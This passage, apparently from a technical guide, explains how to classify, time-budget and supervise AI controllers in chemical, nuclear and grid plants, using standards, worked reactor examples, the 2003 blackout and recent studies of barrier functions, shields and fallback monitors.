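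How much the class matters depends on the level. At levels A1 to C, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate way to use class III technology when it published the report in 2024. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. Level D is also the only level that allows the AI to keep learning in service, so on a strict reading, the chiller controller that its developers retrained every day would be acceptable only at that level.

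This gives owners a strong reason to claim level D, so reviewers have good reason to examine that claim. Putting the AI on a separate computer is not enough to justify level D if its commands can still drive the process towards a trip.

ISO and IEC are drafting more detailed advice on the same subject in a technical specification, TS 22440. The comment period closed in April 2026 for its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which covers examples of application.

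### Three systems under both schemes

The Yokkaichi column controller moves valves without prior approval, so it falls on the autonomous side of the regulators' chart. The plant kept its alarms and interlocks. If these can handle any bad command, a controller failure has little effect on safety and the controller belongs in region two. If a bad command could cause an accident faster than the interlocks could respond, it would belong in region four. Under the ISO/IEC scheme it is level C, because poor control could trigger the interlocks more often. Level D would require evidence that no valve command could do this, which would be hard to provide for a controller designed to move the process.

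AI that monitors a nuclear plant is harder to classify. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's RegLab project, which brings together experts from across the nuclear field to examine new technologies, focused its first cycle on real-time monitoring (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026). Suppose such a monitor watches for faults and alerts the crew. If the crew keeps all its existing alarms and uses it as an extra, the monitor fits region one and level C. If it runs diagnostics inside the safety system, it is level A2. If the owner removes conventional alarms and relies on the monitor, a failure could be serious, and the system moves up to region three.

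Even region three may be too low a grade for that last case. The crew can check a warning before acting on it, but if the monitor misses a fault, they have nothing to check. For fast faults, the plant then depends on the AI working properly, as it does in region four, even though the AI never operates a valve.

A tool that helps engineers write the trip logic for a safety system is the simplest of the three to grade. The engineers have weeks to test each suggestion, so the tool belongs in region three. It is level B1 because the finished trip will act automatically, and neither scheme treats the tool as harmless merely because it is slow.

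### More demands on the safety system

The regulators use an example to show the limits of a low grade. An AI analyses maintenance data for a reactor's turbine plant and decides which maintenance items the operator can reduce. If it cuts the wrong item, the turbine may trip more often without good reason. This can cause reactor trips, each of which is a demand on the reactor's safety systems. The AI can therefore make the plant less safe, even though it seems to pose little risk to the reactor, is not connected to any safety equipment and does not work in real time.

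A short formula gives the size of the effect:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability that the safety system fails on demand

Suppose a plant has 0.1 demands a year on its safety system, which fails once in 100 demands. The expected rate of hazardous events is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years. If AI raises the demands to 0.2 a year, the rate doubles to 0.002, or one every 500 years. To restore the original rate, the owner would need a safety system that fails once in 200 demands.

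If the minute-by-minute controller makes 5.3 wrong outputs a year, only one in 53 has to lead to a demand to add the extra 0.1 demands a year. By the same formula, a controller that keeps the process steadier and halves the demands to 0.05 a year also halves the hazardous events. ISO/IEC includes both increases and decreases in demands in its example of level C.

The formula assumes that the new demands are of a kind the safety system can handle. An AI that moves several valves at once might make pressure rise faster than the designers allowed for, and the failure rate of one in 100 would then no longer apply. Demands are also so rare that a few years without one cannot show whether their rate is 0.1 or 0.2, so proving low failure rates takes other kinds of evidence.

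### Missed alarms and false alarms

An anomaly detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Faster checking affects these two errors differently, so a single accuracy figure is of little use.

A detector that checks the plant every minute and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will give about 5.3 false alarms a year. If the fault it is meant to detect occurs once in ten years and it catches 90% of such faults, it will give 0.09 genuine warnings a year, so only about one warning in 59 will be genuine. Checking every ten minutes with the same error rate per check would reduce false alarms to about one every two years, but a real fault could go unnoticed for almost ten minutes.

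More frequent checks do not multiply missed alarms, and they give the detector more chances to catch a fault if its misses are independent. But if the fault produces a pattern that the detector has learned to treat as normal, the detector will miss it every time. This is a concern because dangerous faults are rare and training records contain few of them. Gebhardt and colleagues note that the shortage of examples can lead to more false alarms as well as more missed threats. They also cite a nuclear anomaly detector that gave promising test results but still needed improvement on faults that caused only a small deviation. Early warning is most useful when the deviation is small, because the crew still has time to act.

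The consequences also differ. If the detector only advises, a false alarm takes up the crew's attention, and after dozens of them people may stop responding. If the detector triggers an automatic shutdown, a false alarm stops the plant and may put a demand on other safety equipment, as an unnecessary turbine trip does. A missed alarm has no immediate effect, so it can go undiscovered until the plant needs the warning.

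An owner should ask a supplier for both the number of false alarms per year and the share of real faults missed. If a fault occurred once in ten years and lasted ten minutes, a detector that never gave a warning would still score more than 99.999% on minute-by-minute accuracy.

### Acting too late

Doing nothing can also be an error. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) analyses what can go wrong when control passes between an AI and a person. Its list of unsafe behaviour includes late or missing actions as well as wrong ones. The AI might request help only when the process is already in a critical phase, or stop monitoring before the person has fully taken over. The paper cites a 2010 incident at the American nuclear plant Arkansas Nuclear One, which did not involve AI. Control-rod operation was not fully transferred from automatic to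 manual, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 is a well-documented example of what can happen when live monitoring fails. It cut power to an area with about 50 million people, according to the interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). AI was not involved. A conventional alarm program failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and The Register (2004) stressed that it failed silently. The blackout therefore does not show how often AI goes wrong, but an AI monitor that stopped working without notice could leave operators in the same position.

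The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official final report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes how FirstEnergy's alarm system failed. Shortly after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until the input buffers overflowed. FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn that the alarm system had failed. At 14:41 the main server went down and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, so the backup gave little protection, and it too failed 13 minutes later.

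Several things made the failure hard to see. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. After technical staff restarted the main server at 15:08, diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff had not told the operators about the server failures and did not check with them that the alarms worked.

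Meanwhile, between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. After the second, the load on the third jumped from about 82% of its normal rating to 120%, and it failed within ten minutes. The regional grid coordinator had its own live tool for predicting overloads, but the tool's model still included the first failed line, so it did not warn that losing the second would cause an overload.

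The operators had other sources of information. A neighbouring utility called at 14:32 to ask about a brief line failure, and again at 15:19 to confirm it. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. Most of the control system was still collecting valid measurements, and the operators could have searched them by hand if they had known they needed to. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm system.

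The failed alarms were only one cause. FirstEnergy had also let trees grow too close to its lines and did not routinely study what would happen if it lost another line. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that investigators concluded the utility could still have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. These cuts might not have saved the third line, which had already touched a tree twice, but they would have kept the next major line in service. But the first recorded sign that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer problem is a call to the technical staff at 15:42.

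## Working out how much time there is

By the time FirstEnergy's staff recognised that their computers had failed, it was too late to make the load cuts that investigators later modelled. An owner who installs real-time AI can work out beforehand how long the plant can tolerate a wrong command, and how much of that time will pass before a correction takes effect. The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends heavily on when the owner starts counting and whether they use average or worst-case delays.

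### Ten minutes in a cooled reactor

Take a chemical reactor that produces heat and needs constant cooling. It runs at 80°C, its safety system trips at 100°C, and it becomes unsafe at 110°C. An AI controls the cooling valve. If it wrongly closes the valve, the reactor heats up by 3°C a minute, so

process safety time = (110 − 80) / 3 = 10 minutes

IEC 61511 is the main standard for safety systems in the process industries. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), applies to chemical plants, refineries and non-nuclear power stations, among others. Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee that maintains the standard, explains its timing rules in a 2025 podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. The available time is counted from a failure in the process or in the ordinary control system, so a wrong command from the AI starts the count, even though the AI is not part of the safety system.

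The standard describes process safety time as a property of the process only, so a faster AI can't lengthen it. But the owner can shorten it by reducing the safety margin to increase output, which at 86°C cuts it from ten minutes to eight.

The constant heating rate is a simplification, because reactions speed up as they get hotter. Suppose the rate starts at 3°C a minute and doubles with every 10°C rise. The reactor then reaches 110°C in 4.2 minutes instead of ten, and the last stretch, from the trip point to the unsafe temperature, takes 36 seconds instead of 3 minutes 20 seconds. For a real reactor, engineers have to get these times from tests or a model of the reaction. The rest of the example uses the constant rate, except where stated.

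### Adding up the delays

Suppose a supervisor, a function outside the AI that checks what it does, can hand the cooling back to a conventional controller. The reactor keeps heating while the supervisor and the equipment carry out the handover.

| Step | Delay | Time since the fault | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor responds | 30 s | 0 min 30 s | 81.5°C |
| Data transport and inference | 10 s | 0 min 40 s | 82°C |
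| Supervisor confirms the fault | 60 s | 1 min 40 s | 85°C |
| Control switches over | 5 s | 1 min 45 s | 85.25°C |
| Valve opens | 15 s | 2 min | 86°C |
| Cooling takes effect | 60 s | 3 min | 89°C |

The rule is that everything has to fit, with some time to spare:

detection + decision + actuation + the plant's own response + margin ≤ process safety time

IEC 61511 similarly requires engineers to specify how fast each safety function must respond to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. That clause does not apply to the supervisor here, which belongs to the ordinary control system, but the reactor's heating still limits the time available to respond.

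The correction takes three of the ten minutes, and the temperature peaks at 89°C, well below the trip temperature. That leaves seven minutes before the reactor becomes unsafe, but only 3 minutes 40 seconds before it trips. Any time an operator needs has to come out of the 3 minutes 40 seconds.

A faster model would help very little in this plant, because even instant data transport and inference would save only ten seconds, or 0.5°C. Confirming the fault and waiting for the cooling take up two of the three minutes. Cutting the confirmation to 20 seconds would save 2°C, but the supervisor would then judge from a third of the readings and would probably raise more false alarms.

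Some AI systems have a similar wait built into their input. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* (2026) gives a time budget for an AI that reads a fusion diagnostic. The model needs 128 microseconds of samples, and the median time from the last sample to the delivered result is 92 microseconds. Both are design figures, not measurements. The paper reports them separately because quoting only the 92 microseconds would leave out more than half of the time since the first sample. In a chemical plant, a detector that averages five minutes of readings may need minutes of abnormal data before it reacts, however fast its computer is.

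The total time also has to be divided among the parts of the chain, because each supplier needs to know its own limit. Marszal points out that a valve maker needs to know how fast the valve must move. Kenexis usually specifies ten seconds for a safety function: one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve, because valves travel roughly an inch a second. A 30-inch valve needs an exception, and somebody has to check that the process can wait for it. An AI supplier also needs its own limit, which in the reactor example is ten seconds, including data transport.

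### Where the clock starts

The safety system has far less than ten minutes, because it does nothing until the temperature reaches the trip point. Marszal describes a reactor whose coolant pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, the temperature climbs through its normal range, and heat then has to pass through the thermowell, the metal sleeve around the sensor. The safety system can't use any of that time, so his committee plans to add another term, maximum equipment response time, measured from when the sensor is hot enough to set off the trip. He expected the new edition in 2026, but the document set IEC (2026) published in February still contained the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment.

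In the cooled reactor, the sensor reading lags by 30 seconds, so the true temperature is 101.5°C when the reading reaches 100°C. That leaves 8.5°C, or 2 minutes 50 seconds. If the trip works by restoring the cooling, which takes a minute to have an effect, the logic and the valve have to finish within 1 minute 50 seconds.

*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note for safety engineers, uses the older term, process safety time, for the shorter interval from the trip point to the hazard, because nobody may know when the original fault began. This affects a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the process safety time. The supervisor's three-minute response passes easily if the process safety time is ten minutes, but fails if it is measured from the trip point, which gives 3 minutes 20 seconds. The reactor would reach 109°C by the end of that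 response, 20 seconds before the hazard.

### Worst cases and margin

Marszal says a safety function doesn't have to respond in half the available time, as long as it is fast enough. Dearden keeps a margin to allow for equipment that slows down with age, as dirt makes valves stick and insulates sensors. He calculates that the half-time rule allows the response time to grow by about 7% a year, compounded over ten years. He suggests starting with an assumption of 7% a year for equipment prone to fouling and 0.5% for electronic logic.

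If the combined delay of the reactor's sensor and valve grew by 7% a year, it would be 90 seconds after ten years instead of 45. The whole correction would then take 3 minutes 45 seconds, and the temperature would peak at just over 91°C. The AI's latency can also increase if an update brings in a larger model or network traffic grows, so engineers need to measure it again after such changes.

Average delays are a poor basis for these calculations. *Sugar Shack 4.0* (2025) cites an experiment in which a computer controlled an electric motor over a network, with 300 milliseconds for each cycle. The round trip took 190 milliseconds on average, but the slowest took 355, longer than the cycle allowed. A Siemens manual, *Configuring the safety program*, tells engineers always to assume the maximum response time. The definition in the OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* goes further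 and counts the worst case when the safety function itself has errors or failures.

Adding up the worst case for every step can be justified because the delays can peak together. A plant disturbance can produce a flood of alarms and data, which may slow the network, the AI's computer and the control system at the same moment, just when the plant needs the correction. If the delays were independent, they would rarely all peak together, and the sum could be too pessimistic.

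### How delay makes a loop unstable

A correction can arrive well within the process safety time and still do harm. When a reactor's temperature swings slowly up and down, a good controller adds cooling while the reactor is hot and reduces it while the reactor is cold. If every correction arrives half a cycle late, the extra cooling comes when the reactor is already cold, and the swings grow.

Engineers express this lateness as phase, in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. A loop's phase margin is the extra lag it can take before its swings stop dying away. They measure the margin at the crossover frequency, where a disturbance that travels once round the loop comes back the same size. It is roughly the fastest swing that the loop can still correct. A delay of τ seconds uses up part of the margin:

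phase lost in degrees = ω_c · τ · 180/π

where ω_c is the crossover frequency in radians per second. At 0.5 radians per second, one swing takes about 12.6 seconds. A delay of half a second then costs about 14 degrees. A loop with a 45-degree margin has none left at a delay of about 1.6 seconds, even if the controller's commands are otherwise perfect. A loop ten times faster reaches that point at 0.16 seconds. A slow temperature loop with a crossover of 0.01 radians per second can take 79 seconds.

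Engineers try to stay well short of these limits, because swings last longer as the margin shrinks. If the valve holds each command until the next one arrives, this also adds an effective delay of about half the interval between commands. An AI with half a second of latency that updates once a second therefore reduces the loop's phase margin by about 29 degrees at 0.5 radians per second. Latency alone would reduce it by about 14 degrees.

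Du and Chan (2026) apply this theory to language models in their survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop*. They treat the time a model takes to answer as a delay and a failed request as a lost message, after which the loop keeps using the last value it received. They recommend that the language model act only as a slow supervisor, adjusting targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the process stable between adjustments.

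According to the survey, such an arrangement should remain stable if the inner loop can absorb a disturbance of limited size and the model's errors stay within a limit with high probability. The resulting deviation then grows with the size of the errors and the time between the model's answers. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The limit on errors is the weak point, because a language model can return 800°C as easily as 80°C. In practice, something outside the model has to impose the limit.

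### Variable delays and old data

A steady delay is easier to handle than a changing one. If every answer takes two seconds, an engineer can tune the loop for two seconds or have the controller predict that far ahead. If answers take anywhere from one to ten seconds, no single setting will suit every delay.

An experiment with two small electric heaters shows how a slow AI can make its own delays longer. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that had to hold the heaters' average temperature steady while a fan cooled one of them. One agent proposed power settings, others checked them, and a rejected proposal went back for another attempt. On the physical heaters, using GPT-3.5, now an old model, decisions took 11 to 73 seconds, with an average of 34. The heaters kept running during these delays, so the readings no longer matched the expected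 values, which led to more rejections and longer delays. The temperature error was about 35% larger than with a PID controller.

In a simulation that paused while the agents worked, decisions took 12 seconds on average and 93 seconds at the slowest. A supplier who tests a slow AI on a simulator that waits for it won't see how the delay would affect a running plant.

Time stamps help a controller recognise old data. The sensor or local controller has to stamp each reading with the time the instrument took it, not the time the message arrived. If all the clocks agree, the AI's computer can then work out each reading's age and reject those that are too old. In the heating reactor, a reading that is 40 seconds old is 2°C too low. A frozen reading, the fault in FirstEnergy's paper charts, is more dangerous because it looks like a steady process.

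### Missed deadlines and watchdog timers

Something other than the AI has to detect when an answer is late, usually a watchdog timer. The timer counts down and triggers a preset action, such as a switch to conventional control, unless the program resets it first. Its setting belongs in the time budget. A ten-second watchdog matches the reactor's allowance for data and inference, whereas a 60-second one would let the reactor heat up by another 2.5°C before triggering the action.

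Programmable logic controllers repeatedly read their inputs, run their program and write their outputs, and a built-in watchdog limits how long each cycle can take. Zamora-Arranz, Garcia-Bringas and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging programmable logic controllers for machine learning applications in industrial setups*, explain that the type of Siemens controller they used halts all its tasks if a cycle exceeds the configured maximum. The limit on their controller can be set as high as six seconds, but plants usually set it to a few milliseconds. An AI calculation that runs too long on such a controller can therefore shut down every other loop the controller runs.

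The team split long calculations over many cycles so that the other tasks could run in between. The answer then comes later and is based on older readings. A calculation spread over 20 cycles of ten milliseconds each takes 200 milliseconds. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes the same approach for a conventional predictive controller.

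A watchdog timer can detect that a program has stopped producing results, but not that its results are wrong. A badly designed one can miss the stoppage too. A signal that only confirms that the program is running would not have revealed FirstEnergy's frozen alarms. A safer design lets the program reset the timer only when it has produced a new result from recent, time-stamped readings.

### Local and cloud computing

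CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of plant control, and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control. Cloud connections may add transmission delays. The agencies advise owners to test an AI system's latency as part of its safety checks and to ask whether it can run on site without a continuous connection to the supplier.

They also give latency as a reason to limit active control without a human in the loop. Latency is a good reason to keep AI out of fast loops, but adding a human doesn't make up for a slow AI, because waiting for a person's approval adds to the delay.

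A computer inside the plant avoids the internet but still has delays. *Performance, latencies and configuration*, from the German automation company Beckhoff, divides its machine-learning server's response time into communication, server overhead, inference and the wait for the controller's next cycle. Beckhoff's software reports the inference and server times separately from the rest, so a buyer can see what causes the delay. According to Beckhoff's *Execute AI model*, requests can also queue behind others with higher priority, so each has a time limit.

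Software written for ordinary computers can also be a problem. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports that an ordinary inference interface was rejected for the British fusion machine MAST-U because its response times were long and irregular and it could request more memory during a run. The replacement reserves all its memory before it starts.

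Cloud control is feasible for slower processes. *Sugar Shack 4.0* cites one system that ran control loops in the cloud for sites on three continents by compensating for the delay, and another that was reliable when the process could tolerate a delay of 150 milliseconds. Google's cooling AI sent its commands from the cloud every five minutes. At that interval, a half-second round trip hardly matters, but a 20-minute outage means four missed commands, so lost connections are a bigger concern than speed.

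### How fast current models are

Small neural networks can run fast enough to control very fast machines. In *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control*, Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025) trained a network to control a magnetically levitated carrier of the kind that moves goods in factories. The network ran on a standard industrial PC and had to finish within 250 microseconds. The team ran three sizes of network a million times each. In their slowest runs, the smallest took 137 microseconds and the next 242, but the largest took 478 and would have missed the deadline. Even the smallest took 965 microseconds when the code did not use instructions that let the processor do several multiplications at once.

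At 4,000 cycles a second, a million runs cover little more than four minutes of operation. A delay that occurs once in ten million cycles would probably not show up in such a test, yet it would occur about 35 times a day. The second network has only eight microseconds to spare, which leaves almost no room for such a delay.

Specialised chips are faster still. *Real-Time Plasma State Prediction via FPGA-Accelerated Quantized Recurrent Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2026) reports 2.64 microseconds per prediction on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The same network took about 240 times as long on an ordinary processor and about 410 times as long on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip. The A100 gets its speed from processing many inputs together, but a control loop supplies them one at a time.

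Programmable logic controllers are at the other extreme. Zamora-Arranz and colleagues ran a tiny network, with three inputs and three hidden units, on a Siemens controller. It processed 100 examples in two to three milliseconds, or 20 to 30 microseconds each. Larger networks would be much slower. The team's best time for multiplying two 72-by-72 matrices was 91 milliseconds, or about a quarter of a microsecond per multiplication. At that rate, a network that needs a million multiplications would take about a quarter of a second. Training the tiny network on 10,000 examples took between 9 and 14 minutes.

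Language models are slower because they write their answers piece by piece. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a survey of telecoms research, reports tens of milliseconds per piece for models with 30 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on one high-end chip. It puts a whole response at between 200 milliseconds and several seconds. At 20 milliseconds per piece, a 50-piece answer takes a second, and writing 3,000 pieces of reasoning first would add a minute.

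The other recent measurements come from driving and flight rather than plants, but they fall in a similar range. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) tested three sizes of the Llama 3 model for a driving assistant on a local workstation. The slowest of 300 runs took 186 milliseconds with one billion parameters, 250 with eight billion and 613 with 70 billion. The developers used these figures as deadlines, although 300 runs are far too few to establish a worst case. In *LLMs for High-Frequency Decision-Making* (2026), a general model with three billion parameters took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds on average to choose a flight command, and a version trained for the task took 95 to 144 milliseconds.

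On ordinary processors, none of the models tested in *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) could answer within 100 milliseconds. Model size did not reliably predict speed. A model with 2.7 billion parameters took 3.1 seconds, while one with 3.8 billion took 0.9 seconds.

The phase formula converts these times into loop speeds. A delay adds ten degrees of phase lag if one oscillation at the loop's crossover frequency lasts 36 times as long as the delay. In the table, the ten degrees cover only inference delay, so delays from sensors, networks and valves would make the usable loops slower.

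| Model and hardware | Inference time | Shortest swing at a cost of 10° | Suitable uses, on timing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma network on an FPGA | 2.64 µs | 0.1 ms | Fusion plasmas, power electronics |
| Levitation network on an industrial PC | 242 µs (slowest) | 9 ms | Motors, magnetic levitation |
| Three-billion-parameter language model trained for one task | 144 ms (average) | 5 s | Slower flow and pressure loops |
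| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, on a workstation | 613 ms (slowest) | 22 s | Level and temperature loops |
| General three-billion-parameter language model | 2.5 s (average) | 90 s | Slow temperature loops |
| Language-model agents on the physical heaters | 73 s (slowest) | 44 min | Advice, occasional set-point changes |

Even the agents would be fast enough to supervise the cooled reactor. Their slowest decision took 73 seconds. If that replaced the ten seconds for data and inference, the correction would take just over four minutes and the temperature would peak at about 92°C, below the trip temperature. The reactor whose heating rate doubles every 10°C would trip after about 3 minutes 36 seconds, before the correction was complete.

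## Limiting the AI's commands and falling back to conventional control

A correction in the cooled reactor takes three minutes to work, and a reactor that heats faster as it gets hotter may overheat before then. Its owner needs to block bad commands before they reach the valve, and to detect any that get through early enough for another controller to take over. Clause 10 of ISO/IEC's technical report describes three arrangements that an owner can use alone or together: a supervisor that confines the AI to safe commands, a conventional back-up that takes control when a monitor detects a fault, and several AI models whose outputs the system compares.

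### Fixed bounds and rate limits

The cheapest protection is a fixed bound on the command. A simple model of the reactor shows how much it can do:

dT/dt = 3 − 6u

Here T is the temperature in °C, t is the time in minutes and u is the opening of the cooling valve, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). With the valve closed, the reactor heats by 3°C a minute. A half-open valve holds the temperature steady, and a fully open one cools the reactor by 3°C a minute.

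An engineer might forbid any valve opening below 0.2. This stops the AI from closing the valve completely, but at 0.2 the reactor still heats by 1.8°C a minute and trips after about 11 minutes. To prevent that, the engineer would have to raise the bound to 0.5, and then the AI could never warm a reactor that was too cold.

Fixed bounds fail here because the reactor has inertia. Its temperature depends on all the cooling it has received, not only on the latest command, so an opening of 0.2 is harmless at 75°C and dangerous at 95°C. ISO/IEC considers such limits usually inappropriate for dynamic systems. It also warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it just mimics the limiter, which removes the reason for installing the AI.

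A rate limit restricts how fast the command can change. If the opening can fall by at most 0.05 a minute, the AI needs ten minutes to close a half-open valve. The reactor then takes about eight and a half minutes to reach 91°C, instead of 3 minutes 40 seconds. But the same limit would slow an urgent opening, so in this plant it should apply only to closing, and not to the fallback controller at all.

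According to *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, filters that smooth out sudden changes in commands are already common in industry because they make actuators last longer. These filters also slow the commands. In the paper's simulated reactor, a command took about two minutes to have 63% of its effect on one input and about four minutes on the other. The time budget should include these delays too.

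### Barrier functions

A better supervisor changes the limit as the plant approaches danger. It can do this with a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the state of the plant. The function is positive inside the safe envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside. In its simplest form, the supervisor accepts a command only if

dh/dt + α · h ≥ 0

The constant α sets how quickly the plant may approach the edge of the envelope. Far inside the envelope, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the plant cannot cross it. If the AI's command breaks the condition, the supervisor replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general version of the condition, with a function of h in place of α · h.

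For the reactor, the engineer could put the edge at 95°C, five degrees below the trip. Then h = 95 − T, and the condition becomes

3 − 6u ≤ α · (95 − T)

The left side is how fast the reactor is heating. With α at 0.2 per minute, the limits are as follows.

| Temperature | Fastest permitted heating | Smallest permitted valve opening |
|---|---|---|
| 80°C | 3°C a minute | 0 |
| 85°C | 2°C a minute | 0.17 |
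| 90°C | 1°C a minute | 0.33 |
| 95°C | none | 0.5 |

At 80°C the supervisor accepts any valve opening the AI requests. At 90°C it raises a request for 0.2 to 0.33 but leaves a request for 0.6 unchanged. Even if the AI always requested a closed valve, the reactor temperature could approach 95°C but not exceed it.

This assumes that the supervisor knows the true temperature and that the cooling works at once. In the reactor, the sensor, data transport, valve and cooling together take 1 minute 55 seconds. With α at 0.2, the temperature would still level off at about 95°C. With α at 0.5, the supervisor would not restrict the AI until 89°C, but the temperature would peak at nearly 98°C. The engineer has to choose between restricting the AI early and letting the temperature overshoot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that guarantees proved for continuous time do not automatically hold when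 a controller works from samples or acts late.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, faced the same problem on an electricity grid. Their ideal filter keeps the grid's frequency within its limits, but it needs a central computer and a model of the whole grid. The practical version runs on each inverter (the electronics that connect a battery or solar farm to the grid) and uses only local estimates of frequency. They calculated how far the frequency could exceed its limits because of the filter's slowness, changing loads and estimation errors, and tested the design in a detailed simulation of a standard 39-node grid. An owner should ask a supplier for a similar calculation, because a claim that a system is "provably safe" may apply only to the ideal version.

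According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the main difficulty is finding a valid h, because real actuators have limits. In the reactor whose heating rate doubles every 10°C, the reaction adds 6°C a minute at 90°C, the most that a fully open valve can remove. Above 90°C no command can stop the temperature from rising, so an envelope with its edge at 95°C would offer no protection.

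A valid barrier function can also leave the plant in an undesirable state. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites research on filters that create unwanted resting points and lasting oscillations. If the AI kept requesting too little cooling, the reactor would stay near 95°C indefinitely. ISO/IEC notes that these methods do not steer a plant back to safer conditions, and suggests using the barrier as a signal to bring in a conventional controller.

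### Simulating each command first

Some supervisors test a command in a simulator before allowing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the term "shield" for a supervisor that overrides a learned controller only when the controller chooses an unsafe action, and used a water tank as an example. Recent versions supervise language models that choose set points.

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, let a language model choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. The supervisor copied the column's state, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits. If the copy broke any limit, the supervisor kept the last target it had accepted.

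In six of ten runs at one difficult operating point, the language model working alone treated the column's drifting purity as the new target, which made the column drift further. The supervisor cut the worst accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77 and the median from 6.4 to about 0.5. A conventional predictive controller's error was about 0.38 on this kind of task across all the operating points. The unsupervised language model had about a third of the predictive controller's error on another task, bringing the column to its target from an unusual starting state.

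The supervisor accepted the early drifting targets because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it intervened, the last accepted target had drifted too. When the AI later tried to return to the correct purity, the supervisor blocked the move as physically infeasible. Rosenthal concludes that the supervisor "contains; it does not recover". Adding one line to the AI's instructions eliminated the drift in all ten runs, so it was a better remedy for this fault than the supervisor.

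Many of the supervisor's interventions were pointless. It blocked 590 proposals in 250 runs, 534 of them because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. It replaced a wrong target with the correct one in 318 cases, but in 221 it blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same target. The other 51 blocks ended the run because the supervisor had not yet accepted a target it could return to. All 50 runs at one operating point ended at the first step, which made that point unusable. An engineer could avoid much of this by leaving room between the target and the limit and by choosing a default target before the AI starts.

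In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) tested a similar arrangement on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Language models could change set points, turn on ready-made control loops or start approved procedures, but could not move valves. A validator limited the size and frequency of changes. For most changes, it also compared six-hour simulations with and without the change, and rejected any that would cause a trip, make one happen sooner or reduce the safety margin too much.

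Four model configurations each completed 39 runs of 48 simulated hours, and three of the 156 runs ended in a trip. A stripped-down conventional controller tripped in 15 of its 39 runs, but the full conventional system never tripped. The AI configurations produced between 6% and 12% less on average than the full conventional system. The models intervened in 40 of the 60 AI runs where the right decision was to do nothing, and one of these interventions caused a trip.

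The validator checked one move at a time, looking six hours ahead. In the runs that tripped, individually acceptable moves together drained or overfilled a vessel over 10 to 22 hours. The models and the validator also used the same simulator, which had the exact state of the plant and the disturbance under way. No real plant has such a simulator, and any error in a shared one could mislead both the AI and the validator.

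Alhazmi also repeated the 39 runs with the main model but without the validator, and the model still completed all of them without a trip. These runs therefore provide no evidence that the validator prevents accidents. When a stricter supervisor blocked unnecessary interventions in a small pilot with another model, the share of time that the AI ran the plant without handing over to an operator fell from 100% to 41%.

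*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports a much larger benefit on a small simulated grid. After a line was lost, a learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 steps out of 200. Adding a shield extended this to 158 steps, and also redesigning the controller extended it to all 200. Malik describes the line limits as hard constraints, yet with the shield alone the peak load averaged 14% above the limit. A shield can reject commands that would overload a line, but it may have no command that removes an overload caused by the lost line.

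On a much larger grid, the controller lasted all 200 steps with or without a shield. These results are weak evidence for installing a shield on a real grid, because they are averages of about 20 runs and the paper still contains a note about replacing its figures.

### Detecting that the AI has gone wrong

An AI can still issue wrong commands within its limits, so a plant also needs monitors to determine when to stop using it. Each kind of monitor fails to detect some problems.

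| Trigger for fallback | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Plant states unlike the training data | Wrong commands in familiar states |
| Command outside its bounds | Absurd commands | Wrong commands within the bounds |
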